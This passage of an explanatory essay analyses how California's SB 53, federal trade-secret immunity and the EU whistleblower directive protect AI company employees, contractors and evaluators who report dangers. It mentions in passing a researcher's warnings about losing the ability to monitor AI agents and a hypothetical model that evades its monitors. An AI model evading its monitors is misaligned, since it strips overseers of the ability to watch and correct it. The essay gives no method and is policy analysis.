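These rules would have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI warned him for sending directors a memo about weak security, months before it dismissed him in 2024. Under SB 53, he would have had to show that his job covered the relevant risks and that a theft of the model weights could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack.

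If she gives the memo to **a nonprofit evaluator or a journalist**, California law probably doesn't protect her. Neither recipient is listed in SB 53 or section 1102.5, and neither counts as an official or a lawyer under the federal immunity. The company could dismiss her for breach of confidentiality and sue her for disclosing the architecture, even if everything in the memo were true and the danger serious.

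She might argue that the federal immunity covers confidential disclosures made to an official "either directly or indirectly". If she gave the memo to an evaluator solely to pass on to the attorney general, a court might accept the evaluator as a go-between. This would be a considerable risk, because the statute does not say who may act as one. She could instead have a lawyer pass on the memo, since the statute names lawyers.

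In the EU, a researcher might have less protection for sending a confidential memo to an evaluator than for going to the journalist, even though the evaluator is the more discreet recipient. Under the conditions described above, the directive protects public disclosure, which it defines as making information available in the public domain. A confidential memo to an evaluator is neither public nor a report to an authority.

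### What this means for staff who work with evaluators

In most conversations with a company's evaluators, its researchers explain a test or hand over a transcript because the company wants them to. This is not whistleblowing, and whistleblower law neither forbids nor protects it, so a researcher has to rely on the company's permission. If she notices something dangerous during this work, telling METR does not replace a report to a manager or the attorney general.

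The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could have legal claims even if no statute covers their contacts with outsiders. They deny disclosing secrets, and Korbak says he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. If he gave managers those warnings and reasonably believed that the danger met SB 53's threshold, the law may have protected the warnings. He would have to show that they contributed to his dismissal. A protected report does not shield an employee from punishment for a separate breach, so OpenAI could answer that it would have dismissed him anyway for using Signal. It would need clear and convincing evidence of that.

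Evaluators' staff have less protection. SB 53 covers the developer's employees, but LawAI finds that it does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation. If METR's embedded team reported Anthropic to the attorney general and Anthropic then ended the team's access, the team would have no claim under SB 53. The federal immunity would protect team members from trade-secret liability if they reported a suspected violation in confidence, but it would not restore their access.

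The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of SB 53 that protected contractors as well as employees. The final version leaves out contractors, including those AI companies often hire to attack their models and look for weaknesses, who are among the people most likely to discover a danger.

### The case for wider protection

Supporters of wider protection argue that the public depends on insiders. In their 2024 letter, current and former AI company employees wrote that companies had "only weak obligations" to share information with governments "and none with civil society", according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 has since imposed some reporting duties, but the people who can tell the authorities when a company ignores those duties are mostly its employees.

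The limits on subject matter are hard to defend. An engineer cannot reliably predict whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 60, and she may stay silent if her job depends on the answer. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure reporting channel and the requirement to post employees' rights at work, but considered the protections inadequate overall.

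Companies reasonably worry that broader laws would protect leakers. An employee could send a valuable design to a reporter or a friend at a rival, then claim she was worried about safety. Someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a weak report to make the dismissal harder. Even an honest whistleblower may misjudge which details are harmless.

These objections are much weaker when a public official receives the report. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* exempts covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, so a competitor cannot obtain them with a records request. Protecting contractors, or lowering the threshold for harm, would bring the attorney general more reports without giving rivals any new access. More reports would take up companies' and officials' time, and some would be mistaken, but these are smaller problems than a leaked design.

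The worry about leaks is much stronger when employees disclose information to journalists, whose job is to publish. The signers of the 2024 letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that they asked companies not to retaliate against someone who goes public after the official channels have failed. The EU directive similarly puts official channels before public disclosure. A legislature could also require public disclosures to omit technical details that readers do not need, since the public can understand that a model evades its monitors without learning how many times its layers repeat.

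Evaluators can keep secrets and often understand the evidence better than a state official would. A law could protect disclosures to qualified evaluators, provided they accept a legal duty of secrecy and pass serious findings to the authorities. Each new recipient would slightly increase the chance of a leak. Companies would probably object more to losing their choice of evaluator, since an employee could take evidence to an organisation her employer had never agreed to give access.
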